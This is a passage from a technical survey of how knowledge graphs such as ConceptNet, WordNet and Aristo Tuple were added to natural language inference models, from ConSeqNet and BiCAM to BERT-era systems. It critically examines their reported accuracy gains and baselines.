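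$$\text{score}(h, r, t) = \frac{1}{n_h\, n_t}$$

where $n_h$ is the number of triples in the graph with head $h$ and $n_t$ the number with tail $t$. This favours facts about rare concepts, so a link between "abdication" and "resignation" would normally outrank one between "girl" and "person". They also left out some of ConceptNet's older entries that only one volunteer had contributed. The rule is cheap to apply, but it takes no account of what the two sentences are about beyond the words they contain.

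### Text, graph or both

ConSeqNet combines a text model and a graph model that can each predict a label alone, so the two can be compared directly. The text model is match-LSTM, which is much like ESIM. It aligns each hypothesis word with the premise, builds the same four-part comparison, and processes the comparisons with a recurrent network. Unlike ESIM, it does this in only one direction. The graph model matches concepts instead of words in a similar way, starting from knowledge graph embeddings.

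Wang, Kapanipathi and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the concepts. These are the accuracies on SciTail's 1,304 development pairs, about half of which are entailments:

| Concepts supplied | Average number (premise, hypothesis) | Graph only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those mentioned in the sentences | 9, 6 | 72.3% | 87.2% |
| Those and all their direct neighbours | 369, 312 | 68.2% | 87.3% |
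| Those and concepts on short paths between them | 23, 15 | 71.7% | 87.3% |

Adding every neighbour lowered the graph half's accuracy by four points, presumably because several hundred mostly irrelevant concepts drowned out the six or nine that the sentences mention. In this experiment, all three combined models did slightly worse than the text half alone, which reached 88.5%.

Wang, Kapanipathi and colleagues argued that the graph was still useful because at least one of the two halves was right on between 91.6% and 93.1% of pairs, which they called the "oracle" score. The graph half with all neighbours was also right on almost 40% of the pairs that the text half got wrong. These results are no evidence that the graph half has useful information that the text half lacks, because SciTail has only two labels. Random guessing would be right on 50% of the pairs that the text half got wrong,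 which would give an oracle score of about 94%.

Their comparison of graphs has a similar problem. On the development pairs, a combined model scored 88.6% with ConceptNet, 87.6% with WordNet and 87.3% with DBpedia. But they used ready-made vectors for ConceptNet and trained their own for the other two with TransH, a relative of TransE. When they used TransH for ConceptNet too, its score fell to 87.6%, the same as WordNet's. ConceptNet's advantage seems to have come from better vectors, not necessarily from more useful facts.

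The best version took only the mentioned concepts, in order of appearance, and ran match-LSTM over them. It reached 89.6% on the development pairs and 85.2% on the test pairs, where the text half alone reached 84.2%. Adding KIM's five WordNet numbers to the same text model gave 84.3%. The one-point gain from ConceptNet is about 21 pairs out of 2,126, close to one standard error of the test score. This version uses no triples, because it treats the concepts as a sequence of words and ignores the edges between them, so it only adds a second set of vectors for words already in the text.

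### Selecting neighbours with a random walk

KES was meant to bring in the structure that ConSeqNet leaves out. It starts with the concepts in both sentences, adds all their direct neighbours, and then ranks the neighbours with Personalized PageRank. This is a version of the method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. Imagine somebody wandering along the edges of the graph and every so often jumping back to one of the mentioned concepts. Neighbours that link to several of the mentioned concepts get more visits. In the long run, the share of visits each concept gets, $\mathbf{R}$, satisfies

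$$\mathbf{R} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{R} + \alpha\,\mathbf{p}$$

where $\mathbf{A}$ contains the probabilities of moving from one concept to another, $\alpha$ is the probability of jumping back, and $\mathbf{p}$ spreads the jumps evenly over the mentioned concepts. KES divides the scores by the highest one and drops neighbours below a threshold.

The threshold determines how much outside knowledge KES adds. An SNLI pair mentions 11.5 concepts on average, and KES adds about 20 more at a threshold of 0.2 but only about 3 at 0.8. Kapanipathi and colleagues had planned to use one threshold per dataset, but tuning it separately for each model worked better. The best values ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 with no clear pattern.

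A graph convolutional network then encodes the selected part of the graph. In each layer, every concept $u$ gets a new vector computed from its neighbours' vectors:

$$h_u^{\text{new}} = \rho\Big(\sum_{r}\ \sum_{v \in N_r(u)} \frac{1}{c_{u,r}}\, W_r\, h_v\Big)$$

Here $N_r(u)$ contains the neighbours that relation $r$ links to $u$, $W_r$ is a matrix the network learns for $r$, $c_{u,r}$ is a scaling constant, and $\rho$ is a nonlinear function. KES also adds one artificial node linked to all the premise's concepts and another linked to all the hypothesis's concepts. The classifier receives the sum of all concept vectors, the vectors of these two nodes, and the base model's output.

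Separate matrices could let the network treat an Antonym edge differently from a Synonym edge, but Kapanipathi and colleagues used only two kinds of edge, one for everything in ConceptNet and one linking each concept to itself. The network therefore had information that two concepts were linked but not how, unless the starting vectors happened to encode the relation.

They attached KES to four text models and tested each on four datasets:

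| Text model | SciTail | MultiNLI | SNLI | One-word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match-LSTM | 82.5 → 82.2 | 71.3 → 71.7 | 83.6 → 83.9 | 65.1 → 78.7 |
| match-LSTM with BERT vectors | 89.1 → 90.7 | 78.0 → 76.7 | 85.8 → 86.0 | 59.4 → 77.6 |
| HBMP (encodes each sentence separately) | 81.4 → 83.5 | 69.3 → 68.4 | 84.6 → 83.8 | 60.3 → 63.6 |
| Decomposable attention | 76.6 → 72.4 | 64.9 → 71.9 | 79.3 → 85.6 | 51.3 → 59.8 |

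Each cell gives the text model's accuracy in per cent, first alone and then with KES.

On the three ordinary datasets, the graph helped in seven comparisons and hurt in five. The two largest gains, for decomposable attention on SNLI and MultiNLI, were over an unusually weak baseline. Parikh and colleagues had reported 86.3% for that model on SNLI, which is higher than this version scores even with the graph. The same model lost four points on SciTail, where Kapanipathi and colleagues suspect the graph hurts because premises and hypotheses already share many words.

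The one-word test was the only one on which every model improved, in two cases by more than 13 points. Gains that large are far beyond chance, but 87.4% of the test's examples are contradictions, so always answering contradiction would still beat KES's best score. Without accuracies for each label, it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from recognizing particular contrasts and how much from answering contradiction more often.

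Adding a graph does not always improve accuracy on this test. When Kapanipathi and colleagues ran their own implementation of ConSeqNet on it, accuracy fell from 65.1% for the text model to 61.1%, which surprised them. A possible reason is that ConSeqNet has no information about links between concepts, which a test of word relations requires.

### Paths between subjects, verbs and objects

KGNLI assumes that the relationship between two sentences depends mainly on how their subjects, verbs and objects relate to each other. It parses both sentences, pairs subject with subject, verb with verb and object with object, and uses random walks to find up to ten paths between the two words of each pair. If one object is "piano" and the other is "music", a path might run from piano through "IsA instrument" to "UsedFor music". A recurrent network reads each path $l_i$ as a sequence of concepts and relations,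 and the model averages the results:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BiLSTM}(l_i)$$

It then combines the vectors for the three word pairs and passes them to the classifier with the output of a text model built much like ESIM. Unlike KES, it keeps the type of every relation. A path can also join two facts that mean little separately, which a single triple can't do.

KGNLI may not have received facts like those in the piano example. Wang, Li and Zeng say they used Microsoft's Concept Graph because it covered their datasets best. Concept Graph grew out of Probase, a taxonomy that mostly records which things are kinds of other things, whereas the relations in their example, such as UsedFor and HasSubevent, are ConceptNet's.

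KGNLI scored 88.9% on SNLI, against 88.0% for ESIM. On MultiNLI it scored 79.1% on the matched test and 78.2% on the mismatched one, against 76.8% and 75.8% for ESIM. On the one-word test it scored 67.1%, only slightly more than ESIM's 65.6%, because the word that changes is often not a subject, verb or object. In one pair, a man rides a bicycle up a brick wall in the premise and up a cement wall in the hypothesis. KGNLI extracts "man", "ride" and "bicycle" from both sentences, so it doesn't look up "brick" and "cement".

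Wang, Li and Zeng then changed KGNLI to look up the two words that differ on this test, and its score rose to 84.1%. So the graph can supply the missing relation if the relevant words have already been identified. But the changed version got 88.0% on SNLI, the same score as ESIM. Ordinary sentences have no rule as simple as "find the word that differs", and Wang, Li and Zeng name the choice of key words as the main problem for future work.

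KGNLI's most striking gain was on SciTail, where it scored 84.3% and ESIM scored 70.6%. When Wang, Li and Zeng removed parts of the graph component, accuracy fell only slightly, to 82.4% with paths for subjects alone, 81.7% for verbs alone and 82.0% for objects alone. They did not report a score for KGNLI's text model without any paths, which would show how much the graph contributed. Match-LSTM, a close relative of ESIM, scored between 82.5% and 84.2% on SciTail without a graph, so KGNLI's text model might have scored in that range too.

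### BiCAM: which triples it retrieves

BiCAM leaves the base model's sentence encoder unchanged and adds a separate encoder for triples. Gajbhiye and colleagues wrote five rules for retrieving the triples, which they illustrate with the SNLI premise "A white horse is pulling a cart while a man stands and watches" and the hypothesis "An animal is walking outside".

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
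| 1. Remove function words | white, horse, pulling, cart, man, stands, watches | animal, walking, outside |
| 2. Find triples between two words of the same sentence | (horse, HasProperty, white), (cart, RelatedTo, horse) | (animal, AtLocation, outside) |
| 3. Find triples from a word in this sentence to a word in the other | (horse, IsA, animal), (horse, RelatedTo, animal), (horse, AtLocation, outside) | (animal, RelatedTo, horse), (animal, Antonym, man), (animal, DistinctFrom, man) |
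| 4. Keep one RelatedTo triple at random and remove duplicates | (horse, HasProperty, white), (cart, RelatedTo, horse), (horse, IsA, animal), (horse, AtLocation, outside) | (animal, AtLocation, outside), (animal, RelatedTo, horse), (animal, Antonym, man) |

If the first four rules find nothing, the program applies the fifth, picking a word at random and retrieving one of its Entails, Synonym or Antonym triples. A pair for which ConceptNet has nothing relevant therefore still gets a triple, possibly about a word that has no bearing on the label.

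Rule 4 reduces the number of vague RelatedTo triples, but it chooses which one to keep at random, which is crude. In the example, it keeps the link between "cart" and "horse", even though both words already occur in the premise. The triple (animal, DistinctFrom, man) also disappears, although none of the stated rules removes it. Gajbhiye and colleagues may have counted it as a duplicate of the Antonym triple.

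A reader would probably label this pair entailment. The most helpful of the seven remaining triples is (horse, IsA, animal), a hypernym relation that KIM would also have had, since WordNet contains it. (horse, AtLocation, outside) is closer to commonsense knowledge, and it makes it more likely that this horse is outdoors. A model that has learned to associate antonyms with contradiction may take (animal, Antonym, man) as evidence for the wrong label. No triple covers the remaining step, that a horse pulling a cart is normally walking. ConceptNet may well lack this fact, and if it has it as a longer phrase, rules that look up single words would miss it.

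### BiCAM: from triples to a vector

Each concept and relation in the retrieved triples gets a vector from holographic embeddings (HolE), introduced in *Holographic Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Rosasco and Poggio, 2015). HolE scores a triple with the shift-and-multiply formula given earlier. Nickel and colleagues present this operation, circular correlation, as a compressed version of multiplying every number in the head by every number in the tail. For vectors of length $d$, using all those products would require $d^2$ numbers for each relation, while circular correlation needs only $d$.

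A small invented example shows why the direction of a fact matters to it. Let the head "tinsel" be $(1, 0, 2)$ and the tail "decoration" be $(0, 1, 1)$. Shifting the tail by zero, one and two places and multiplying gives

$$(1\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 1,\ \ 1\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 0,\ \ 1\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 0 + 2\cdot 1) = (2, 1, 3)$$

Swapping the two concepts gives $(2, 3, 1)$. If the vector for IsA is $(0, -1, 1)$, then "tinsel is a decoration" scores $-1 + 3 = 2$ and "a decoration is tinsel" scores $-3 + 1 = -2$. The first number is the same in both directions because it measures the similarity of the two vectors, which is useful for relations such as Synonym.

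HolE can represent a clean graph well. In a test on WordNet, Nickel and colleagues hid one concept of each test triple and ranked all 40,943 concepts as possible answers. HolE ranked the right one first 93.0% of the time, and TransE 11.3%. On a subset of Freebase, a graph of general facts, HolE ranked the right answer first 40.2% of the time. Gajbhiye and colleagues set an easier task, telling true triples from false ones, but their embeddings got only 62.8% to 69.4% right. These embeddings evidently captured much less of their graphs. One likely reason is that a large share of ConceptNet's triples record only that two things are related, and a randomly generated false triple may be as plausible as a true one of this kind.

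This weakness may matter less than it seems, because the encoder can use the vectors as labels. For instance, it can learn that a certain relation vector often goes with contradiction, even if the vectors are no good for judging whether a fact is true. The weakness does limit how well BiCAM handles concepts that were rare in training, since for those it depends on similar concepts having similar vectors.

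The encoder itself is a convolutional network. It lines up the vectors of all the triples for one sentence, so the four premise triples in the horse example become a sequence of 12 vectors. Each filter covers three vectors at once and moves on by three, so it always sees exactly one triple:

$$c_j = f\big(W \cdot [h_j ; r_j ; t_j] + b\big), \qquad \hat{c} = \max_j c_j$$

The filter learns $W$ and $b$, and $f$ sets negative values to zero. The filter produces one number for each of the four triples, and the network keeps the largest. With many filters, this gives a vector that indicates which kinds of triple were present.

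Gajbhiye and colleagues also tried recurrent networks, which did considerably worse. They explain that a recurrent network interprets each word in light of the words before it, so in the sequence (outside, Antonym, inside), (table, RelatedTo, eating) it would connect "inside" with "table", although the two facts are unrelated. The convolution avoids this because each filter covers only one triple. For the same reason, it can't combine two triples when the conclusion depends on both, as the contrast between wheat and corn depends on both being cereals.

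### Fusing the two vectors

BiCAM now has the base model's vector for the premise, $p$, and a vector for the premise's triples, $p_{cs}$. Instead of simply placing them side by side, it multiplies them. Each number in the fused vector is

$$z_i = \sum_{f=1}^{k} (u_{if}^{T}\, p)(v_{if}^{T}\, p_{cs}) = p^{T}\Big(\sum_{f=1}^{k} u_{if}\, v_{if}^{T}\Big)\, p_{cs}$$

where $u_{if}$ and $v_{if}$ are vectors that the network learns. The right-hand side shows why the method is called bilinear: $z_i$ is a weighted sum of every product of a number in $p$ and a number in $p_{cs}$. Learning a separate weight for every product would take a very large matrix for each $z_i$, so the method builds the matrix from $k$ pairs of vectors, which is much cheaper.

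Multiplication lets the effect of a fact depend on the sentence. For example, an Antonym triple could push the prediction towards contradiction in one kind of sentence and have no effect in another. The model repeats this step for the hypothesis, then gives the classifier the two original sentence vectors and the two fused ones.

BiCAM still receives the facts late. Its classifier gets one summary of all the triples for a sentence, with no direct record of which words each triple was about. KIM instead attaches each relation to the pair of words it concerns and weights it by how strongly the model aligns those words.

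### What BiCAM gained

| Dataset | Base model | Without a graph | With ConceptNet | With Aristo Tuple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Decomposable attention | 86.3% | 86.7% (+0.4) | – |
| SNLI | ESIM | 88.0% | 88.8% (+0.8) | – |
| SciTail | Decomposable attention | 72.3% | 76.8% (+4.5) | 77.3% (+5.0) |
| SciTail | ESIM | 70.6% | 77.6% (+7.0) | 78.6% (+8.0) |

Gajbhiye and colleagues conclude that BiCAM generalizes across base models, datasets and graphs. It raised accuracy in all six combinations, and neither ConSeqNet nor KES did so across as many. But the SNLI gains are small, and the larger SciTail gains depend heavily on the baselines.

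The 0.8-point gain on SNLI amounts to about 80 test pairs. Gajbhiye and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, and Weissenborn and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same model differed by up to a point. Gajbhiye and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of triples, and the highest points on the SNLI curves are exactly their reported test scores, 88.8% with seven triples and 86.7% with five. They seem to have chosen the number of triples by test accuracy, which would make the gain look somewhat larger than it is.

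All four baseline scores are identical to those in earlier papers. If Gajbhiye and colleagues copied them, each gain reflects both the triples and any difference in how the two groups trained the base model. Scores for the same base model can vary widely on SciTail. Decomposable attention scored 72.3% in Khot and colleagues' experiments, 74.3% in a second paper and 76.6% in the KES experiments, always without outside knowledge. The highest of these is 0.2 points below BiCAM's score with ConceptNet.

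ESIM's 70.6% is the most doubtful baseline. Khot and colleagues got the same score from a model with 20 parameters whose only input was the share of the hypothesis's words and short word sequences that also occur in the premise. ESIM has 4.3 million parameters and SciTail has fewer than 24,000 training pairs, so ESIM has plenty of room to improve without being given any facts.

Khot and colleagues themselves improved on it with their Decomposed Graph Entailment Model (DGEM). DGEM builds its graph from the phrases in the hypothesis and the relations between them, not from an outside source, then checks how well the premise supports each. For the hypothesis that stems transport water through a system of tubes, it checks the phrases "stems" and "a system of tubes" and whether the premise supports the link "through". DGEM scored 77.3%, and 70.8% without the relations.

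Other text models did even better. *Compare, Compress and Propagate* (2018) describes CAFE, which summarizes each word's alignment in a few numbers and passes them to a recurrent network. *End-Task Oriented Textual Entailment via Deep Explorations of Inter-Sentence Interactions* (2018) presents DeIsTe, which was about five points more accurate than DGEM.

| Model | Outside knowledge | SciTail test |
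|---|---|---|
| ESIM | None | 70.6% |
| Word overlap, 20 parameters | None | 70.6% |
| Decomposable attention, three implementations | None | 72.3%, 74.3%, 76.6% |
| BiCAM with decomposable attention | Aristo Tuple | 77.3% |
| DGEM | None | 77.3% |
| BiCAM with ESIM | Aristo Tuple | 78.6% |
| DeIsTe | None | 82.1% |
| match-LSTM, two implementations | None | 82.5%, 84.2% |
| CAFE | None | 83.3% |
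| KGNLI | Concept Graph | 84.3% |
| ConSeqNet | ConceptNet | 85.2% |

BiCAM's best result is 1.3 points above DGEM, which Gajbhiye and colleagues call the previous state of the art, but by 2018 at least three models without outside knowledge had scored 82% or more. BiCAM's eight-point gain is therefore a poor estimate of how much triples help on SciTail, though they may still be useful. A better test would add the same component to a model that already does well on the text alone. The closest experiments are ConSeqNet's, where the score rose by one point, and KES's on match-LSTM, where it fell by 0.3.

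### General facts and science facts

Aristo Tuple beat ConceptNet on SciTail by 0.5 points with decomposable attention and by 1.0 with ESIM. It also needed fewer triples, 7 and 11 compared with ConceptNet's 11 and 15. This fits the idea that specialized facts suit a dataset of science questions. But the differences are only 11 and 21 test pairs, about a standard error or less, so the ranking of the two graphs is tentative.

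*Bridging Knowledge Gaps in Neural Entailment via Symbolic Models* (Kang, Khot and colleagues, 2018) gives a better estimate of what Aristo Tuple contributes. Its system, NSnet, splits the hypothesis into short statements. Decomposable attention compares each statement with the premise, a second component counts the exact words the two share, and a third looks for similar facts in Aristo Tuple. In one example, the premise calls the aorta a large blood vessel carrying blood away from the heart, and the hypothesis calls it a major artery. The premise alone would fit "major vein" equally well, so choosing between them requires the outside fact that the aorta is an artery.

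This kind of lookup risks confirming a hypothesis without regard to the premise, which the RTE challenge organizers had disallowed. Kang and colleagues tried to avoid this by using only simple facts, with one or two words in each position, that could fill a gap but not prove a whole hypothesis.

NSnet scored 77.9%, compared with 74.3% for decomposable attention alone. Removing the science fact lookup lowered the score by 2.1 points, less than half of what BiCAM appeared to gain from the same graph and base model. Removing the count of shared words lowered it more, by 3.2 points.

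Even when the lookup helps, the retrieved fact may not be the reason. One hypothesis was that a cell wall is found in plant cells but not in animal cells. The neural part gave it a probability of 0.47, just too low for entailment. The most similar fact in Aristo Tuple was that cells are located in animals, which does not support the hypothesis, and its similarity score was only 0.07. A simple version of the system combined the scores so that each could only raise the total, which brought the result to 0.50 and changed the prediction to entailment, the correct answer.

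### Fusion, noise and misleading facts

Gajbhiye and colleagues tested other ways of fusing the triples with ESIM's sentence vectors on SciTail, using Aristo Tuple each time:

| Fusion method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding the vectors, after one or two extra layers | 72.5%, 73.3% |
| Placing them side by side | 74.6% |
| Side by side, after one or two extra layers | 75.5%, 74.3% |
| Multiplying element by element, after one or two extra layers | 76.4%, 76.8% |
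| Combining differences and products | 77.6% |
| Bilinear pooling | 78.6% |

Every version used the same graph and the same base model, yet the scores differ by six points. With plain concatenation, the gain over ESIM's published score is 4.0 points, half of the headline figure. Adding layers to the other methods did not reliably help, so Gajbhiye and colleagues ruled out the explanation that bilinear pooling scores best only because it has more parameters. But none of these runs removed the facts while keeping the rest of the component, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the triples and how much from the extra classifier layers and normalization that come with them. The papers on ConSeqNet, KES and KGNLI also lack a run with random or scrambled facts, a control that later researchers added for models of this type.

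BiCAM's accuracy peaked at 5 or 7 triples on SNLI and at between 7 and 15 on SciTail, and then declined. Gajbhiye and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to SciTail's longer, more complex sentences and its small training set, which leaves more gaps for outside facts to fill. Accuracy declined because most of the triples that the retrieval rules find to connect words in the two sentences are irrelevant to the label, and each extra one gives a filter another chance to respond to irrelevant information.

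In one pair from SNLI's test set, the premise is that four boys are about to be hit by an approaching wave, and the hypothesis is that a giant wave is about to crash on some boys. BiCAM retrieved the triples (wave, RelatedTo, crash) and (crash, IsA, hit) and labeled the pair correctly, while ESIM got it wrong. The second triple provides the link the pair needs between "hit" in the premise and "crash" in the hypothesis.

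In the other pair, the premise mentions a red truck parked beside a blue building on fire, and a man in a green vest running towards it. The hypothesis is that the burning blue building smells of smoke. ESIM classified the pair correctly and BiCAM did not. The retrieved triples list red as an antonym of blue, blue of green and green of red. Such facts can help in SNLI, where a red truck in the premise and a blue truck in the hypothesis would count as a contradiction. Here the building is blue in both sentences, and the hypothesis never mentions the red truck or the green vest. KIM would probably have aligned "blue" with "blue" and given the contrast with "red" little weight. BiCAM's encoder has no such alignment, so it can't easily distinguish colour words that describe three different objects from a real conflict over one.

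## 2018–2021: pretrained language models and what a graph still added

BiCAM and other systems of its time added facts to models that had learned almost everything else from labelled inference pairs. From 2018 on, researchers could start from pretrained language models such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, which were much stronger. Without a graph, BERT reached 90.6% on SNLI and 84.6% on MultiNLI's matched test, compared with 88.6% and 77.2% for KIM, an earlier model that used WordNet.

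### How a model can pick up facts from plain text

BERT's pretraining uses a collection of books and Wikipedia, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Unsupervised Pre-training with Structured Knowledge for Improving Natural Language Inference*. The network learns by predicting hidden words from the rest of a text and by judging whether one sentence followed another in the source text.

Pretraining rewards a network for learning facts without anyone labeling them or writing them down as triples. When "tinsel" is hidden in the invented sentence "They hung tinsel and other decorations on the tree", a network will guess better if its weights reflect that tinsel is a decoration and that people hang it on trees. It can learn contrasts the same way, since sentences such as "he ordered lemonade, not beer" are evidence that the two drinks exclude each other. Pretraining is therefore an alternative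 source of the facts in WordNet and ConceptNet, and it covers whatever people write about, not only what lexicographers or volunteers thought to enter.

Pretraining has a weakness, though. People seldom write commonsense knowledge down, so ordinary text may contain less of it than its importance would suggest.

BERT's architecture also helps. BERT is a Transformer with 12 layers, each of which updates every word's vector by attention to all the other words. It takes the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, so it compares their words in every layer, whereas ESIM aligns them once. Because a word's vector depends on the words around it, "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb get different vectors, a distinction that a ConceptNet node does not provide.

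Researchers can check directly which facts such a network has learned. *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?* (2019) describes a test that turns a ConceptNet triple into a sentence, hides the last concept, and measures the probability the network gives to the right word. In a later version, *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (2022), fine-tuning BERT on ConceptNet triples significantly improved its answers and reduced the overlap between its answers for some pairs of opposite relations. Pretraining had evidently left gaps, including some in how relations differ, which often determines whether a sentence pair is an entailment or a contradiction.

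### BERT and KIM on the same pairs

The most direct comparison of the two sources is in *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on KIM. They trained ten models on SNLI and ran them on Glockner and colleagues' one-word test. These are four of the ten:

| Model | Outside source | Entailment: precision, recall, F-measure | Contradiction: precision, recall, F-measure |
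|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | None beyond word vectors | 0.23, 0.99, 0.37 | 0.99, 0.47, 0.63 |
| KIM | WordNet | 0.45, 0.97, 0.62 | 0.99, 0.79, 0.88 |
| GPT | Unlabelled text | 0.74, 0.85, 0.79 | 0.99, 0.73, 0.84 |
| BERT | Unlabelled text | 0.80, 0.98, 0.88 | 0.99, 0.93, 0.96 |

The models differ mainly in how many contradictions they identify. ESIM identifies fewer than half and labels most of the rest as entailments, which is why its precision on entailment is so low. KIM identifies 79% and BERT 93%.

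Contradictions make up 87.4% of the test pairs, so a system that always answers contradiction would get an F-measure of 0.93 for that class. KIM scores below that and BERT above it. BERT also recognizes 98% of the entailments, so a general tendency to answer contradiction can't explain its score.

Li, Zhu and colleagues also found that only 32 of the 982 entailments hold in one direction but not the other. The rest are paraphrases, where each sentence entails the other. A model that has learned the direction of entailment should accept the 32 one-way pairs and stop accepting them when the sentences are swapped, so its accuracy against the original labels should fall. BERT's accuracy fell by 97 points after the swap, equivalent to 31 of the 32 pairs. GPT's fell by 84, KIM's by 78 and ESIM's by 25. This is good evidence that BERT had learned something about hypernyms, though 32 pairs is a very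 small sample.

They then used the antonym part of Naik and colleagues' stress tests, where every sentence pair is a contradiction. For every two models, they counted the sentence pairs that at least one model labeled correctly.

| Model | In-domain pairs: alone | In-domain: this model or BERT right | Out-of-domain pairs: alone | Out-of-domain: this model or BERT right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.1% | – | 48.2% | – |
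| KIM | 49.1% | 65.2% | 42.6% | 58.0% |
| ESIM | 32.0% | 61.6% | 26.5% | 53.9% |
| GPT | 30.4% | 58.0% | 25.1% | 50.4% |

BERT did better than KIM even on a test whose antonyms come from WordNet. GPT did no better than ESIM, so pretraining alone does not guarantee this kind of knowledge. The paper suggests that training on pairs of sentences may have helped BERT relate words across them.

KIM's 49.1% is hard to reconcile with the 83.2% that Wang and colleagues reported for it on Naik and colleagues' antonyms. Different training data may explain part of the gap, but a 34-point difference for the same model is a reason to be cautious about small gains.

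Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude from the 65.2% that WordNet and pretraining complement each other. This figure is an upper bound, which a combination of BERT and KIM could reach only by picking the right model every time the two disagree. As with ConSeqNet's oracle score, adding a second model also raises the figure whether or not its facts are useful. Adding ESIM, which has no outside facts, takes BERT from 56.1% to 61.6%, so KIM adds 3.6 points more than ESIM does. KIM was right on half of all pairs but only about a fifth of those BERT missed, so the two models mostly fail on the same pairs.

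Their case study gives a better idea of what WordNet could add. When KIM was right and BERT was wrong, WordNet usually contained the relevant pair of words. For example, BERT missed the contradiction between two people inside a café and two people outside it.

The opposite cases fell into two groups. In some, WordNet lacked the pair, as with "sun-lit" and "moon-lit", and BERT had learned the contrast from text. In others, WordNet had the pair, but KIM's attention did not focus on it, as when "South Korean" became "North Korean". A larger database would help with the first group but not the second.

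They also found inconsistent labels in the one-word test. In one example, a woman at a market sits among onions, eggs, tomatoes and beans. The pair is labelled neutral when carrots replace the tomatoes, but contradiction when pumpkins do. Knowing more about vegetables would not help a model get both right.

### Which facts MultiNLI calls for

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, tried to add facts about named things during pretraining. They took about 5 million entities and 24 million triples from Wikidata, a large database of general facts, and learned a vector for each entity with TransE. A separate program finds names in the text and links them to entities. In the sentence "Bob Dylan wrote Blowin' in the Wind", the vector for "Blowin' in the Wind" can encode that it is a song.

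ERNIE keeps six ordinary text layers and adds six that mix the two kinds of vector. If the $j$-th word has the vector $w_j$ and its linked entity has the vector $e_k$, the mixing step is

$$h_j = \sigma(W_t\, w_j + W_e\, e_k + b)$$

where $W_t$, $W_e$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The network computes new vectors for both the word and the entity from $h_j$. During a further round of pretraining on Wikipedia, the program hides 15% of the links between words and entities, and the network has to restore them.

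This helped on tasks about entities. On one dataset where a system must name the relation between two entities, the F-measure rose from 84.9 to 88.3. On MultiNLI, ERNIE scored slightly lower than BERT, with 84.0% against 84.6% on the matched test and 83.2% against 83.4% on the mismatched test. MultiNLI is part of GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks, and Zhang and colleagues took this result to mean that GLUE does not require external knowledge.

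Another reading is that MultiNLI needs knowledge, but not about named entities. In *ERNIE-NLI*, Bauer, Deng and Bansal (2021) took a BERT model that scored 83.9% on the MultiNLI development pairs and examined 40 pairs it got wrong in each genre. In every genre, at least half of these pairs required outside knowledge. In one pair, people cut their expenses "for the Golden years" in the premise and "for retirement" in the hypothesis.

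Naik and colleagues had attributed only 12% of a strong model's errors to missing real-world knowledge and 5% to antonyms. The difference is partly due to definitions. Bauer and colleagues counted specialist knowledge and paraphrases that depend on jargon as well as commonsense, and "golden years" is an idiom that a dictionary could explain. Their figure therefore estimates how often vocabulary and background knowledge matter, combined. They also report that ConceptNet and PPDB, the paraphrase collection, covered at least 70% of the concepts these errors involved. A resource can contain both concepts and still lack the necessary link between them, so the share of errors that the two could fix is probably lower.

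### Positive and negative facts

Bauer and colleagues kept ERNIE's architecture but replaced the entity vectors with vectors for pairs of words. They merged all the relations in their sources into two, positive and negative, according to whether they count for or against entailment. Antonym and DistinctFrom became negative, and Synonym, IsA, RelatedTo and most others became positive.

The program extracts key phrases from both sentences and looks for a relation between a phrase in the premise and one in the hypothesis. It then fine-tunes a copy of BERT to predict whether such a pair is positive or negative. ERNIE-NLI receives a vector for each pair from a layer of this network. Because the network can process any two phrases, it also produces vectors for pairs it did not see in training.

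The mapping is crude because it treats NotCapableOf and NotDesires as positive, just like CapableOf and Desires, although the difference between "can" and "cannot" often separates entailment from contradiction. It also treats the relation between "sugar" and "cream" as positive. In one example with these words, the premise is that Mademoiselle Cynthia never took sugar in her coffee, and the hypothesis is that she often took milk or cream. ERNIE predicted contradiction and ERNIE-NLI correctly predicted neutral, so a positive relation does not force the model to predict entailment.

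Bauer and colleagues varied the mix of facts and compared accuracy on each label with ERNIE's:

| Facts supplied | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet and PPDB (mostly positive) | −0.62 | +0.13 | +2.59 |
| The same, half positive and half negative | +0.22 | +0.96 | −1.06 |
| ConceptNet, PPDB and negative facts from WordNet | −1.00 | +0.66 | +1.41 |
| The same, half positive and half negative | +0.59 | +1.47 | −0.84 |

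The model did better on entailments when the facts were mostly positive, and on contradictions and neutral pairs when they were balanced between positive and negative.

This could mean that the model used the facts, or that it became more inclined towards one answer. The error counts fit the second explanation at least in part. With mostly positive facts, the model missed 90 fewer entailments than ERNIE but wrongly answered entailment on 46 more pairs. When it changed its answer to entailment, it was correct 101 times out of 160 (63%) on pairs with a positive fact and 88 times out of 138 (64%) on pairs for which the program had found no facts. The facts supplied for a pair apparently did not make a switch to entailment more reliable, although training with them may have changed the model more generally.

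ERNIE-NLI's best version reached 84.18%, 0.76 points more than ERNIE but only 0.28 more than the BERT model whose errors had prompted the work. All of these scores come from a single random seed, so variation between training runs could easily explain the gain over BERT.

### WordNet inside BERT's attention

KIM's bonus for related words suits a Transformer, because a Transformer consists largely of attention. Li and Sethy (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference*, used the same five WordNet relations as Chen and colleagues but gave each its own attention head. A layer of BERT has 12 heads, each of which computes its own set of attention weights. In head $i$, the score for two words becomes

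$$s_i(w_1, w_2) = \frac{(L_i w_1)^{T}(R_i w_2)}{\sqrt{d}} + b\,B_i(w_1, w_2)$$

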